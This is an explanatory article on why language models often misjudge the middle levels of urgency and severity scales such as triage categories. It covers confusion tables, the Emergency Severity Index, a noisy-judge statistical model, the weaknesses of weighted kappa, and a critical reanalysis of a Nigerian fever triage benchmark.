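# How language models judge the middle levels of urgency and severity scales

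## What is a graded urgency scale, and what does failing in the middle mean?

A graded urgency scale sorts cases by how soon they need attention. It has a few ordered levels, each tied to a course of action. Emergency nurses use such scales to decide which patient a doctor sees first. Crisis workers use them to assess suicide risk, and moderators use similar ones to grade harmful posts. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do some of this sorting, for example when people describe their symptoms and ask what to do.

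Suppose one side of a person's face has suddenly gone weak, and a model has to answer with one of four letters:

- A: stay at home and watch for changes
- B: make a routine appointment, to take place within weeks
- C: get to a doctor in the next 24–48 hours
- D: leave for an emergency department at once

One-sided facial weakness can be a sign of a stroke, which is a D. It can also come from Bell's palsy, a usually temporary paralysis of the nerve that moves the face. Bell's palsy is a C because it does not threaten the patient's life, but steroid tablets work best in the first three days, so an appointment in a few weeks would be too late. The right letter depends on details such as whether the forehead is also weak (a stroke usually spares it) and whether an arm has lost strength.

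*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health tool, ChatGPT Health, on vignettes, which are short written patient cases. One vignette describes Bell's palsy. Others describe a sore throat with mild fever at A, a growing mole that might be a melanoma at B, and a stroke at D.

The four letters form an ordinal scale, meaning that the levels have a fixed order but the steps between them are not necessarily equal. Urgency increases from A to D. A and D are the end levels, and B and C are the middle levels. A five-level scale has three middle levels.

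The levels represent resources as well as time. In *AcuityBench*, Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues (2026) used the same four letters for 914 cases and told their physicians that the choice between C and D depends partly on resources. C means that an outpatient clinic can do the necessary tests, while D means that the patient needs what an emergency department has, such as rapid laboratory work, imaging, monitoring or immediate treatment.

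Researchers score a model against a gold label, which is the level that experts or a guideline assign to a case. For the ChatGPT Health test, three physicians classified each vignette independently and then reached a consensus. Linzmayer and colleagues kept existing labels that fitted the scale and had five emergency physicians rate each of the other cases. Those physicians could give a boundary label, such as C|D, when two neighbouring levels were both defensible.

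A gold label is a judgement, and some cases have no single right level. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either C or D for a hot, swollen joint that might be infected. Linzmayer and colleagues separated out 217 cases because their physicians disagreed too widely. It makes sense to count a model's answer as an error only where the experts agree.

### How to read a confusion table

A confusion table compares the gold labels with the model's answers. The one below uses invented numbers for 400 cases, 100 at each level. Each row holds the cases with one gold label, and the columns show which levels an imaginary model assigned them.

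| Gold label | Model: A | Model: B | Model: C | Model: D | Level recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 88 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 88% |
| B (weeks) | 30 | 40 | 28 | 2 | 40% |
| C (24–48 hours) | 2 | 8 | 35 | 55 | 35% |
| D (emergency) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 94 | 94% |

Level recall is the share of cases truly at a given level that the model puts at that level. The model put 35 of the 100 cases that belong at C in that level, so its level recall at C is 35%. The correct answers lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right and add up to 257, an overall accuracy of 64%. Neither overall accuracy nor the reassuring 94% catch rate for emergencies shows that the model does well at A and D and badly in between.

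Over-triage means rating a case as more urgent than its gold label, and under-triage means rating it as less urgent. In the table, over-triage lies to the right of the diagonal (97 cases) and under-triage to the left (46 cases). Gaber, Shaik and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating large language model workflows in clinical decision support* that under-triage can delay treatment a patient needs immediately, while over-triage wastes scarce resources and makes other patients wait longer. They note that trauma services aim to keep under-triage at or below 5% and accept over-triage of up to 35%.

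An adjacent error is off by exactly one level. Of the 143 errors in the table, 134 are adjacent. Adjacent errors are better than confusing a stroke with a sore throat, but they can still be serious. For example, rating a D case as C sends a patient with an emergency home for a day or two.

The column totals show how often the imaginary model chose each level. It answered D 151 times, although only 100 cases belonged there, and B only 57 times. A high total can mean that the model has a default level, which it tends to choose when the case does not clearly settle the answer. Test conditions can bring out this habit. The prompt for ChatGPT Health required a one-letter answer even where the system would normally ask a clarifying question first, so it had to choose a level even when the case was unclear.

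Defaulting to one level inflates a model's recall at that level. A model that answered C to every case would have 100% recall at C and zero at every other level. High recall at one level is evidence of skill only if the model does not also assign many cases from other levels to it. Confusion matrix layouts also vary. Linzmayer and colleagues put the model's answers in the rows and the true levels in the columns, so over-triage and under-triage swap sides of the diagonal compared with a matrix that has the true levels in the rows.

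### Ranking cases and drawing the lines

We can picture the model as first estimating severity on a single scale, say from 0 to 100, and then converting that estimate to a lettered level using cut-offs, the points on a severity or probability scale where one level changes to the next. With cut-offs at 20, 50 and 80, a case at 60 becomes a C and a case at 85 becomes a D. A language model may not work this way internally, but the picture separates two abilities that a confusion table mixes together.

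Discrimination is how well a model ranks more urgent cases above less urgent ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random case from the more urgent group than to a random case from the less urgent group, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. If a well-calibrated model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of needing emergency care, about 30 of them will need it.

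A model can rank cases perfectly and still have poor level recall. Suppose the imaginary model gave every true C case a lower severity score than every true D case. It would then have labelled 55 C cases as D only because its cut-off was too low, and raising the cut-off would remove those errors. If the two groups' scores overlapped, no cut-off could separate them, and any change that corrected some C cases would misclassify some emergencies.

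### The Emergency Severity Index

Hospitals use longer scales. The most common in the United States is the Emergency Severity Index, which the emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised in 1998. It has five levels, with level 1 the most urgent and level 5 the least, the reverse of the order of the letters above. The Emergency Nurses Association, which owns the index, reports in its *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) that 94% of US emergency departments use it. Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) give a lower figure of over 70% in *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*.

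A triage nurse works through four questions in order. The first two determine levels 1 and 2 and are only about danger. The nurse first asks whether the patient needs a lifesaving intervention right now, such as help with breathing. If so, the patient is level 1. If not, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk, because the patient is likely to get worse, is newly confused, or is in severe pain or distress. If so, the patient is level 2.

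For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many different types of resource the staff will use before they can decide to admit, discharge or transfer the patient. A patient who needs two or more types is a level 3, one who needs a single type is a level 4, and one who needs none is a level 5. Last, the nurse checks the patient's vital signs. In an adult, a heart rate above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or a blood oxygen level below 92% is a reason to consider a more urgent level.

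The handbook counts blood tests, scans and intravenous fluids as resources, but not tablets, crutches or a repeat prescription. Several blood tests count as one resource, while a blood test and an X-ray count as two. A 22-year-old with pain in the lower right abdomen will probably need laboratory work, fluids and a scan, and so is a level 3. A healthy 19-year-old with a sore throat is a level 4 in a department that routinely takes a throat culture, and a level 5 in one that does not.

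So the same throat complaint, equally dangerous to the patient, can have two different gold labels depending on local habit. The levels therefore do not fit neatly on one severity estimate with cut-offs along it, because the lines around levels 1 and 2 separate degrees of danger, while the lines between 3, 4 and 5 separate amounts of work. A model could judge danger very well and still confuse levels 3 and 4 because it lacks information about what a particular department would order. The index also sets no target time for seeing a doctor, unlike the Australasian, Canadian and Manchester scales that other hospitals use.

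### Two patterns, and three ways to miss the middle

The imaginary model's level recall, from the lowest level to the highest, is 88, 40, 35 and 94%. This is a U-shaped pattern, with accuracy highest at the end levels. In an inverted U-shaped pattern, accuracy is highest in the middle levels. Studies have found both patterns. Gabriel and Olawuyi (2026), in *IyawoBench v2.0*, found the U shape in two of three models on Nigerian fever cases, while Ramaswamy and colleagues found the inverted U in ChatGPT Health. Both findings can be true because the two teams tested different models on different cases, and the Nigerian scale had three levels while the other had four.

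Low recall in the middle also doesn't show which levels the model gave the missed cases instead. A model can rate them too high, as the imaginary one does with C, where 55 of its 65 errors went to D. It can rate them too low, in which case most of the misplaced C cases would be at B or A. Or it can err in both directions, as in the row for B, where 30 cases went down and 30 went up.

Scattering is easy to overlook because the errors in the two directions nearly cancel. The B cases get roughly the right urgency on average, but 60 patients in 100 receive the wrong advice. Scattering may also be harder to correct. Moving a cut-off can correct consistent errors in one direction, but it cannot help when the model has ranked the cases in the wrong order.

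### Why the middle matters

Many of the patients are there. In the 5.3 million US emergency visits that Sax and colleagues examined, nurses assigned level 3 to 61.4% and levels 1 and 5 together to only about 1.4%. These are the levels that nurses chose, and Sax and colleagues point to earlier studies in which nurses used level 3 too freely, so the true share may be lower. Even so, a model that handled only the two end levels well would be of little use to a hospital with patients like these. (Tests written by researchers often have a very different mix, with far more emergencies.)

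The middle levels also affect who waits. According to the CDC's *National Hospital Ambulatory Medical Care Survey*, a sample survey of US hospital visits, Americans made about 155 million emergency visits in 2022. The median wait to see a doctor or other qualified clinician was 16 minutes, but the mean was 38 because some waits were much longer, including about 24 million of an hour or more. Level 1 patients go straight in. For the rest, the level helps determine the order, and according to the nurses' handbook, even some level 2 patients will not get a bed immediately in a crowded department. If a model rates such a patient as level 3, someone whose condition may be about to worsen joins the largest group in the waiting room.

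Outside the hospital, the middle levels are for cases that need a doctor's appointment. The person with the growing mole needs to see a doctor within weeks. If a model rates the case too low, at A, that person may never book the appointment where a doctor would find a melanoma. If it rates the case too high, at D, the person spends hours in an emergency department and will probably leave with a referral to a skin clinic.

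## How well would any imperfect judge do in the middle?

For an imperfect judge, level recall is usually lower in the middle of a scale than at its ends, because a middle level has two borders and an end level has only one. Someone who overestimates the urgency of a stroke still answers D, since there is no higher level. The same overestimate turns a C into a D, and an equal underestimate turns it into a B. Low recall in the middle suggests a special weakness only if it is lower than this border effect alone would produce. A simple statistical model gives a rough estimate of the effect.

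### True severity plus random error

The idea described earlier, that cut-offs turn a severity estimate into a level, is standard in statistics. *A Brief Introduction on Latent Variable Based Ordinal Regression Models* (Wieditz, Miller and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a survey that asked parents whether they would let their child take part in a medical study. Each parent's hidden willingness depends partly on the circumstances, such as how complex the study is, and partly on random error.

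For triage, let s be the true severity of a case and σ the standard deviation of the judge's error, roughly its typical size. If the errors follow a bell curve, the probability that the judge picks a level with lower cut-off a and upper cut-off b is

P(level) = Φ((b − s) / σ) − Φ((a − s) / σ)

Here Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations above its centre. The second term is 0 for the lowest level, which has no lower cut-off, and the first term is 1 for the highest level, which has no upper cut-off.

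Researchers apply models of this kind to language models that grade text. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) derives a model in which the grader makes a noisy estimate of quality and reports the band that contains the estimate. In *AGORA* (2026), each grader has its own cut-offs between ratings. A lenient grader has low cut-offs, so the same rating from two graders can stand for different quality.

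The table below applies the formula to an imaginary scale with five levels. The true severities are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the cut-offs are at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and the error has a standard deviation of 0.5 unless the row lists a different value. The figures do not describe any real model.

| Imaginary judge | Lowest | Second | Central | Fourth | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random error only | 84% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 84% |
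| Random error twice as large | 69% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 69% |
| Estimates halved towards the centre | 16% | 48% | 68% | 48% | 16% |
| Estimates stretched outwards by half | 100% | 48% | 68% | 48% | 100% |
| Estimates one level too high | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 100% |
| Ignores 30% of cases and answers "central" | 59% | 48% | 78% | 48% | 59% |
| Ignores 30% of cases and answers "highest" | 59% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 89% |

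In the top row, a case at severity 0 has a cut-off one standard deviation away on each side. About 16% of a bell curve lies beyond one standard deviation in each direction, so the judge rates 16% of these cases too high, 16% too low and 68% correctly. A case at severity 2 is misrated only if the estimate falls below 1.5, which also happens 16% of the time, so recall there is 84%. Recall is therefore U-shaped across the scale, even though the judge has no default level and perceives every case equally well. Similarly, Wieditz and colleagues note that people's survey answers usually vary little when nearly everyone picks the highest or lowest option, and much more when people spread over several options.

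The judge misses twice as many cases at a middle level as at an end level (32% against 16%). This ratio holds for any size of error, as long as the levels are equally wide and the errors are symmetrical and equally large across the scale. It also holds if the cases are spread evenly within each level instead of all being at its centre, although recall then falls to about 80% at the ends and 61% in the middle.

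This gives a rough benchmark for real results. The imaginary model in the earlier confusion table missed 12% of the A cases and 6% of the D cases, so random error alone would make it miss roughly 12 to 24% of the cases at B and C. It missed 60% at B and 65% at C, far too many for the border effect to explain.

### Estimates that are compressed, stretched or shifted

Suppose the judge also pulls every estimate halfway towards the centre. Cases at severity 2 now get estimates around 1, and they reach the highest level only when the estimate is at least a standard deviation above that. Recall becomes 16, 48, 68, 48 and 16%, an inverted U. On either side of the centre, nearly all the errors are towards it, so the judge underrates severe cases and overrates mild ones.

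Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, found this pattern with the Clock Drawing Test, which helps to screen for cognitive impairment. A patient draws a clock showing ten past eleven, and a clinician scores the drawing from 0 (unrecognisable) to 5 (accurate). The researchers gave several language models 597 drawings, about 100 for each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that deserved a 0. Of the 100 that deserved a 5, it gave 60 a 4 and only 22 a 5. Scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet were shifted even further towards the middle, and GPT-5 showed the same pattern on a second set of drawings from Thailand.

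Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that GPT-5 can distinguish the levels but avoids extreme scores, fits the bottom of the scale better than the top. Their evidence is that GPT-5 gave a 5 to 26 drawings that deserved a 4, but it gave a 5 to only 22 that deserved one. Under the noisy-judge model, if GPT-5 had given accurate clocks higher estimates than nearly accurate ones, more of them would have passed the cut-off for a 5. This suggests that it could barely tell the two groups apart. At the bottom, GPT-5 gave a 0 to 35% of the drawings that deserved it and to only two of those that deserved a 1, so it separated these groups fairly well but set its cut-off for a 0 too low.

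Stretching has the opposite effect. If the judge multiplies each severity by 1.5, recall at both ends is almost 100%, while recall at the second and fourth levels drops to 48%. The central level stays at 68% because stretching does not move a case that lies exactly at the centre. On a four-level scale such as A to D, which has no central level, the same stretch gives a plain U, with recall of about 99, 62, 62 and 99%.

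Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, describe language models' answers with similar quantities, an offset that shifts the answers and a gain that corrects compressed or exaggerated ones. They asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to rate the sentiment of transcribed video clips on a seven-level scale. The true labels tended to be closer to neutral than its answers. Random error alone would produce some of this, since an extreme answer is more likely to be too extreme than too moderate. The same model erred differently on Amazon reviews. Its errors there went in one direction, and it tended to predict fewer stars than reviewers had given.

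Now suppose every estimate is one level too high. Recall is still nearly 100% for the highest level but falls to 16% for the other four. The ranking of the cases is as good as before, and lowering every cut-off by one level instead would produce the same answers. The answers alone therefore cannot show whether a model overestimates severity or sets its cut-offs too low.

Shifts of this kind are common among language models. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary school exam, which is scored from 0 to 1,000. The harshest model scored the same essays an average of 219 points lower than the most lenient one. Yet the models' correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, because adding or subtracting the same number of points from every score does not change a correlation. Replacing a model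 with another version shifted scores by up to 133 points. A similar shift in a triage model would move cases across cut-offs even if the new version ranked patients just as well.

A judge can also fall back on a default level for only some cases. In the last two rows of the table, the judge gives the default answer to 30% of cases, whatever their content, and judges the rest with random error only. If the default is the central level, recall is highest in the centre. If it is the highest level, recall forms a lopsided U, with 59% at the bottom, 48% in the middle and 89% at the top. The difference in shape comes entirely from the default level, because the two judges are otherwise identical.

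### Level widths, gold labels and case numbers

The levels of real scales differ in width. With the same random error, a middle level half as wide as the others would have a recall of 38%, and one twice as wide would have 95%, compared with 84% at the ends. An unbiased judge can therefore produce an inverted U on a scale with a broad middle. Level 3 of the Emergency Severity Index may be broad because it has no upper limit on the number of resource types. No one can measure these widths directly, so comparisons between middle and end levels are always approximate.

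Gold labels contain errors too. If physicians assign them with the same random error as the judge in the top row, and the five levels are equally common, a model that always gives the true level will appear to have a recall of 84, 68, 68, 68 and 84%. A model with that random error would get the same recall against perfect labels. If the model and the physicians both make such errors independently, recall falls to about 73% at the ends and 52% in the middle. A modest U shape may therefore be due as much to errors in the labels as to errors by the model.

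The quality of gold labels varies a lot between studies. In *Investigating LLMs in Clinical Triage*, Lee, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on teaching cases from the Emergency Severity Index handbook, Korean hospital cases that three experts had later relabelled, and hospital records that kept the nurse's original level. With a plain prompt, accuracy was 79% on the teaching cases, 52% on the Korean cases and 57% on the other records. The teaching cases have the clearest labels, but they also contain the most information about each patient, so label quality cannot explain the whole difference.

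Uneven case numbers give a judge a reason to favour the common levels. Suppose there are only two levels to choose between, the central level and the fourth, and cases at the central level are four times as common. A cut-off halfway between them gives 84% recall at both. Moving the cut-off to about 85% of the way from the central level to the fourth maximises overall accuracy, which rises from 84% to 89%. Recall rises to 95% at the common level but falls to 62% at the rarer, more urgent one. Nurses in US emergency departments put about three patients in five at level 3, so a model trained on their records could learn to favour that level simply by maximising accuracy.

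The number of cases at each level also affects the measures themselves. In *Evaluation Measures for Ordinal Regression*, Baccianella, Esuli and Sebastiani looked at hotel reviews, of which 45% had five stars and 3.9% had one. Mean absolute error is the average distance, in levels, between an answer and its gold label. A system trained to predict the reviewers' scores for value for money had a mean absolute error of 0.85. Giving every review the same number of stars did better, with an error of 0.76.

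The proposed remedy is the macro-averaged absolute error, which takes the average error at each level and then averages those figures, so that a rare level counts as much as a common one. By this measure, the trained system's error was 1.09, compared with 1.20 for the best constant answer. The measure still gives the middle an advantage, because the best constant answer is now always the middle level. Adjusting a system to reduce this error may therefore push uncertain cases towards the middle.

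### Scores that miss the fault

The most common summary score for ordinal scales is the quadratic weighted kappa. It corrects for chance and penalises each error by the square of its distance in levels, so an error of two levels counts four times as much as an adjacent error. The formula is

κ = 1 − (observed squared disagreement) / (squared disagreement expected by chance)

The expected disagreement is the average squared distance after randomly shuffling the model's answers among the cases. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) describes kappa as the standard measure in automated essay scoring, and *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) uses it as the main score for language models that sort exam questions into easy, medium and hard.

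Three imaginary models each judge 90 cases at each level of a three-level scale. The first gets every low and high case right but rates every middle case high. The second gets 60 cases right at each level and misses the rest by one level, with its errors on middle cases split evenly between too high and too low. The third answers "middle" every time.

| Measure | Skips the middle | Errs evenly | Always answers "middle" |
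|---|---|---|---|
| Level recall (low, middle, high) | 100, 0, 100% | 67, 67, 67% | 0, 100, 0% |
| Accuracy | 67% | 67% | 33% |
| Answers within one level | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mean absolute error, in levels | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Linear weighted kappa | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0 |
| Closeness Evaluation Measure | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

The model that skips the middle gets every middle case wrong, yet it has a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.80. On the verbal scale used in *Beyond Holistic Scores*, that counts as "almost perfect" agreement. The model that errs evenly has a lower kappa, although its accuracy and average error are the same.

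The model that skips the middle gets a higher kappa because its expected disagreement is larger. Both models are off by one level in a third of the cases, so the observed squared disagreement is 1/3 for each. The model that skips the middle answers only "low" or "high". The squared distance from such an answer to a randomly chosen case is 0, 1 or 4, and averages 5/3, so kappa is 1 − (1/3)/(5/3) = 0.80. The model that errs evenly often answers "middle", which is never more than one level off. Its expected disagreement is therefore only 1.22, and dividing 1/3 by this smaller number gives a lower kappa.

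Warrens (2012) proved a related result in *Some paradoxical results for the quadratically weighted kappa*. If a scale has an odd number of levels and one rater uses them symmetrically (the lowest as often as the highest, and so on), the number of cases that both raters put at the central level has no effect on the quadratic weighted kappa. He gives three tables for a three-level scale that differ only in this number, which is 0, 21 or 71. Exact agreement rises from 45% to 68% to 84%, but kappa is 0.50 each time. Researchers often build tests with the same number of cases at each level, which meets the symmetry condition.

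Warrens recommends linear weights, which penalise an error in proportion to its distance, not its squared distance. With these weights, the score in his tables rises from 0.34 to 0.54 as agreement increases. They do not solve the problem here, because the model that skips the middle still scores 0.67, while the one that errs evenly scores 0.61.

The choice of weights also affects how good a result looks. In *Rating scales to inform balance exercise difficulty during rehabilitation*, patients and physical therapists rated exercises on five levels. The same ratings gave a kappa of 0.58 with linear weights and 0.74 with quadratic weights, which count as "moderate" and "substantial" agreement respectively.

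Kappa can also differ greatly between models that make about as many mistakes as each other. On the hospital records with nurses' labels, Lee and colleagues compared a language model with logistic regression, a simple statistical method. The language model was right in 57% of cases and the regression in 56%, with mean squared errors of 0.56 and 0.55. But the language model's quadratic weighted kappa was 0.56, and the regression's was only 0.31. The kappa formula implies an expected disagreement of about 1.28 for the language model and 0.79 for the regression. The language model's answers must have been more spread out, or further from the nurses' levels on average, and that alone raised its kappa.

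*Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* reports a similar case. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 each agreed with the consensus on 51 or 52% of items, but their linear weighted kappas were 0.19, 0.15 and 0.08. When the researchers grouped the original five scores into three levels differently, the kappas rose to 0.45, 0.50 and 0.31, and Gemini's became the highest. Comparing kappas from different studies is even riskier, because kappa depends on how common each level is and how many levels there are. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against such comparisons for this reason.

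Amigó, Mizzaro and colleagues (2020), in *An Effectiveness Metric for Ordinal Classification*, set out three requirements for a better score. It should not assume fixed distances between levels, it should rise whenever an answer moves closer to the gold label, and it should give more weight to errors in rare levels. None of the established measures they examined meets all three. Accuracy ignores the order of the levels, while mean absolute error and weighted kappa assume distances between them. Rank correlations can be perfect even if every answer is wrong, for example if a model rates every case one level too high.

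Their own Closeness Evaluation Measure meets all three requirements. The more cases lie between two levels, the farther apart it treats them. On a scale for reviewing papers, confusing "weak accept" with "weak reject" is a serious error if most papers fall between the two, and a smaller one if reviewers nearly always take a clear stance. But the measure gives 0.80 both to the model that skips the middle and to the one that errs evenly. It averages over all the levels, so excellent results at the ends can make up for a complete failure in between.

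The share of answers within one level is even less informative on a short scale. A model that always answers "middle" on a three-level scale scores 100%. Zhang and colleagues found the same problem with six levels. GPT-5 was within one level for 92% of the clock drawings and a specially trained image model for 91%, although only GPT-5 consistently pulled scores away from both ends. "Lenient" versions of sensitivity call for the same caution because they count some near misses as correct.

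### What a study needs to publish

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes weighted kappa as useful for ordinal categories. Weighted kappa is a reasonable supplement to the full confusion table, which gives the number of cases in every cell. The table is the essential result because readers can calculate any of the other scores from it but cannot reconstruct it from a kappa or an accuracy figure.

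Studies should report level recall separately for each level, along with the shares of errors that are too high and too low. The direction of the errors helps identify their cause. Random error places similar numbers of middle cases too high and too low. Compression moves cases towards the middle of the scale, while stretching moves them towards the ends. A general shift moves nearly all the misjudged cases in the same direction. An overall count of over-triage and under-triage is not enough, because a model that overrates mild cases and underrates severe ones can look balanced.

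A test with only 20 cases at each level cannot reliably distinguish the 68% recall that random error produces in the middle from the 84% it produces at the ends. With so few cases, a model whose true recall is 68% could easily score anywhere from about 50 to 90% by luck. The test could still detect a drop to 16%.

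## What did the Nigerian fever test find at the middle level?

Gabriel and Olawuyi's *IyawoBench v2.0* (July 2026) has 60 cases at its middle level, enough to show whether a model can handle that level at all. Every case involves a fever with no obvious cause, the most common reason for outpatient primary care visits in Nigeria. Doctors are scarce there, so a community health worker with limited training may have to decide whether a feverish patient needs a hospital.

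The test has 200 vignettes in eight illness categories. They are synthetic: they follow statistics on 1,200 patient visits to 19 primary health centres in Oyo State, in the south-west, and none describes a real person. For each vignette, the model chooses one of three actions:

- treat here (the gold label for 40 vignettes)
- refer today (60 vignettes)
- refer now (100 vignettes)

"Refer today" is the only middle level. Gabriel and Olawuyi say a patient at this level comes back within 24 hours, while a "refer now" patient goes straight to hospital. They tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two open models from Meta, Llama 3.3 70B and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

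### How the models rated the 60 middle cases

Gabriel and Olawuyi describe errors at the middle level with two measures. The middle-tier confusion rate is the share of middle cases that a model puts at another level, or 100% minus level recall. Direction asymmetry is how much more often those errors go in one direction than the other. When a model has a high confusion rate and errors in both directions, they call this "Middle-Tier Instability".

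The paper's formula for direction asymmetry contains a misprint, so the last column below instead shows the difference between the numbers of upward and downward errors, divided by the total number of errors. A value of 0 means an even split, and 1 means all the errors go the same way.

| Model | Treat here (too low) | Refer today (correct) | Refer now (too high) | Confusion rate | Asymmetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
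| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 5 | 51 | 92% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 5 | 34 | 92% | 0.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 31 | 0 | 48% | 1.00 |

Claude and Llama 3.3 70B each got 5 of the 60 cases right. Picking one of the three actions at random would get about 20 right, so these two models were avoiding the middle answer. A score of 5 out of 60 is hard to reconcile with a true recall above about 18% at this level, so luck in the choice of cases cannot explain the gap.

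The same low recall has different consequences in the two models. Claude sent 51 patients to hospital sooner than their labels required, which uses extra money and hospital time but is unlikely to harm many of them. Llama 3.3 70B did this to 34 patients and kept another 21 at the clinic who needed a hospital. Gabriel and Olawuyi call Llama's errors nearly symmetric, which slightly understates the difference between 34 and 21, although a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten if both directions were equally likely.

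Ordinary random error poorly explains Llama 3.3 70B's results, even though the errors go both ways. To produce these results, the noisy-judge model described earlier would need a middle level only about a fifth as wide as the standard deviation of the error. Llama used the three-level scale almost as if it had only two levels, the clinic and an immediate trip to hospital.

### Why the smallest model did best

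Llama 3.1 8B got 31 of the 60 middle cases right, six times as many as either of the other models. But it also answered "refer today" for 77 of the 100 emergencies. It therefore gave this answer at least 108 times, and at most 29% of those answers were correct. Since 30% of all the vignettes belong at the middle level, "refer today" from this model was no evidence that a case was a middle one.

The model was more likely to answer "refer today" for an emergency (77%) than for a case where that was the correct answer (52%). Its higher recall came from defaulting to the middle level, especially for severe cases.

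The model also sent 29 of the 60 middle cases down to "treat here", so a default to the middle level does not fully explain its errors. Every error it made on middle cases and emergencies was downward. A judge who ranked patients reasonably well but set both cut-offs too high would also rate many emergencies as middle cases and many middle cases as "treat here".

The counts give some support to this reading. Llama 3.1 8B gave the top answer to 23% of emergencies and to no middle cases, so those emergencies rank above every middle case. The other 77% rank above the 29 middle cases that it rated too low and tie with the 31 that it rated correctly. With ties counted as half, the AUROC for telling emergencies from middle cases is 0.80.

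Even if Claude had answered "refer now" for every emergency, its answers could not have reached an AUROC of 0.80. The emergencies would have tied with the 51 of 60 middle cases that it also marked "refer now", giving an AUROC of 0.58. The equivalent upper limit for Llama 3.3 70B is 0.72, so the model with the most dangerous answers also separated middle cases from emergencies best. Claude may have recognised differences that it could not express with only three actions to choose from, but someone who saw only its answers could rarely tell a middle case from an emergency.

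### Strict and lenient sensitivity

Sensitivity is the share of emergencies that a test catches, and there are two ways to measure it on a three-level scale. Strict sensitivity counts only the emergencies that the model rates "refer now". Lenient sensitivity also counts those it rates "refer today", because those patients will still get a referral.

Llama 3.1 8B never assigned an emergency to "treat here", so its lenient sensitivity was 100%. Its strict sensitivity was 23%, because it would have delayed care for 77 of the 100 patients who needed a hospital immediately.

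The delay matters for the diseases in this test. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's international guidelines (2021) recommend giving antimicrobial drugs immediately, ideally within an hour, when it is highly likely. A patient with sepsis who comes back the next day would start treatment many hours late.

The first version of the test, *IyàwóBench* (2026), missed this problem. Gabriel published it in May with the same 200 vignettes and six models. It reported only overall accuracy and a "safety score", which fell only when a model answered "treat here" for an emergency. The safety score is the same measure as lenient sensitivity, and all six models scored 100% on it.

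Two of those six had almost zero accuracy because they did not give their answers in the required format. Their perfect safety scores show that the measure is easy to satisfy, since a model that never gives a usable answer never tells an emergency patient to stay at the clinic.

Overall accuracy in the first version was also not very informative, because half the vignettes are emergencies and a program that always answered "refer now" would score 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.5% and Llama 4 Scout 59.5%, but Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B scored below that baseline, at 43% and 39%.

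### Mistakes in the labels and the mathematics

Gabriel and Olawuyi name two other failure modes, Conservative Escalation Bias (rating cases too high) and Systematic Downgrade Bias (rating them too low). They conclude that Claude has the first, Llama 3.1 8B has the second, and Llama 3.3 70B has both as well as Middle-Tier Instability. But the table's labels for Claude and Llama 3.3 70B do not follow from the paper's formal definitions, so the counts are a better guide to what each model did.

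Their Theorem 2 also contains a mistake. It sets a minimum penalty for errors at the middle level by averaging the penalties for an upward and a downward error. The minimum should use the smaller of the two, because a model might make only that kind of error.

Suppose an unnecessary immediate referral carries a penalty of 1 and wrongly keeping a patient at the clinic carries a penalty of 9. The average is 5, so the theorem would give a minimum total penalty of 275 for 55 errors. Claude's 51 upward and 4 downward errors would total only 87. Neither of the paper's mistakes changes the counts in the table above, but the second affects what the paper can prove about penalties.

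### Are the gold labels right?

The evidence for a failure at the middle level depends on 60 gold labels, which are less well verified than those in most of the studies described so far. Gabriel alone assigned them for the first version, without a panel of physicians to check them, and the second version uses the same dataset. It is therefore unknown how often a second clinician would have chosen a different level.

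Some of the labels conflict with published guidelines. *IyàwóBench* labels some sepsis cases "refer today", although it cites the 2021 sepsis guidelines, which call sepsis a medical emergency and recommend starting treatment immediately. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign's newer guidelines for adults keep that advice. A model that answers "refer now" for these cases follows the guidelines, but the test counts its answer as over-triage.

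Pneumonia raises the opposite problem. The test labels it "refer today", but the World Health Organization's *Revised WHO Classification and Treatment of Pneumonia in Children at Health Facilities* (2014) distinguishes severe pneumonia, which needs injected antibiotics, from ordinary pneumonia, which can be treated at home with oral amoxicillin. If a vignette describes a child with ordinary pneumonia, "treat here" is a reasonable answer, but the test counts it as under-triage.

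A model that followed both guidelines could therefore rate some cases labelled as middle higher and others lower, and so appear to have Middle-Tier Instability. This is unlikely to explain all 55 errors that Claude and Llama 3.3 70B each made, because almost none of the cases labelled as middle would then truly belong there, but it could explain many of them. A panel of physicians could determine how many by relabelling the 60 vignettes without seeing the current labels.

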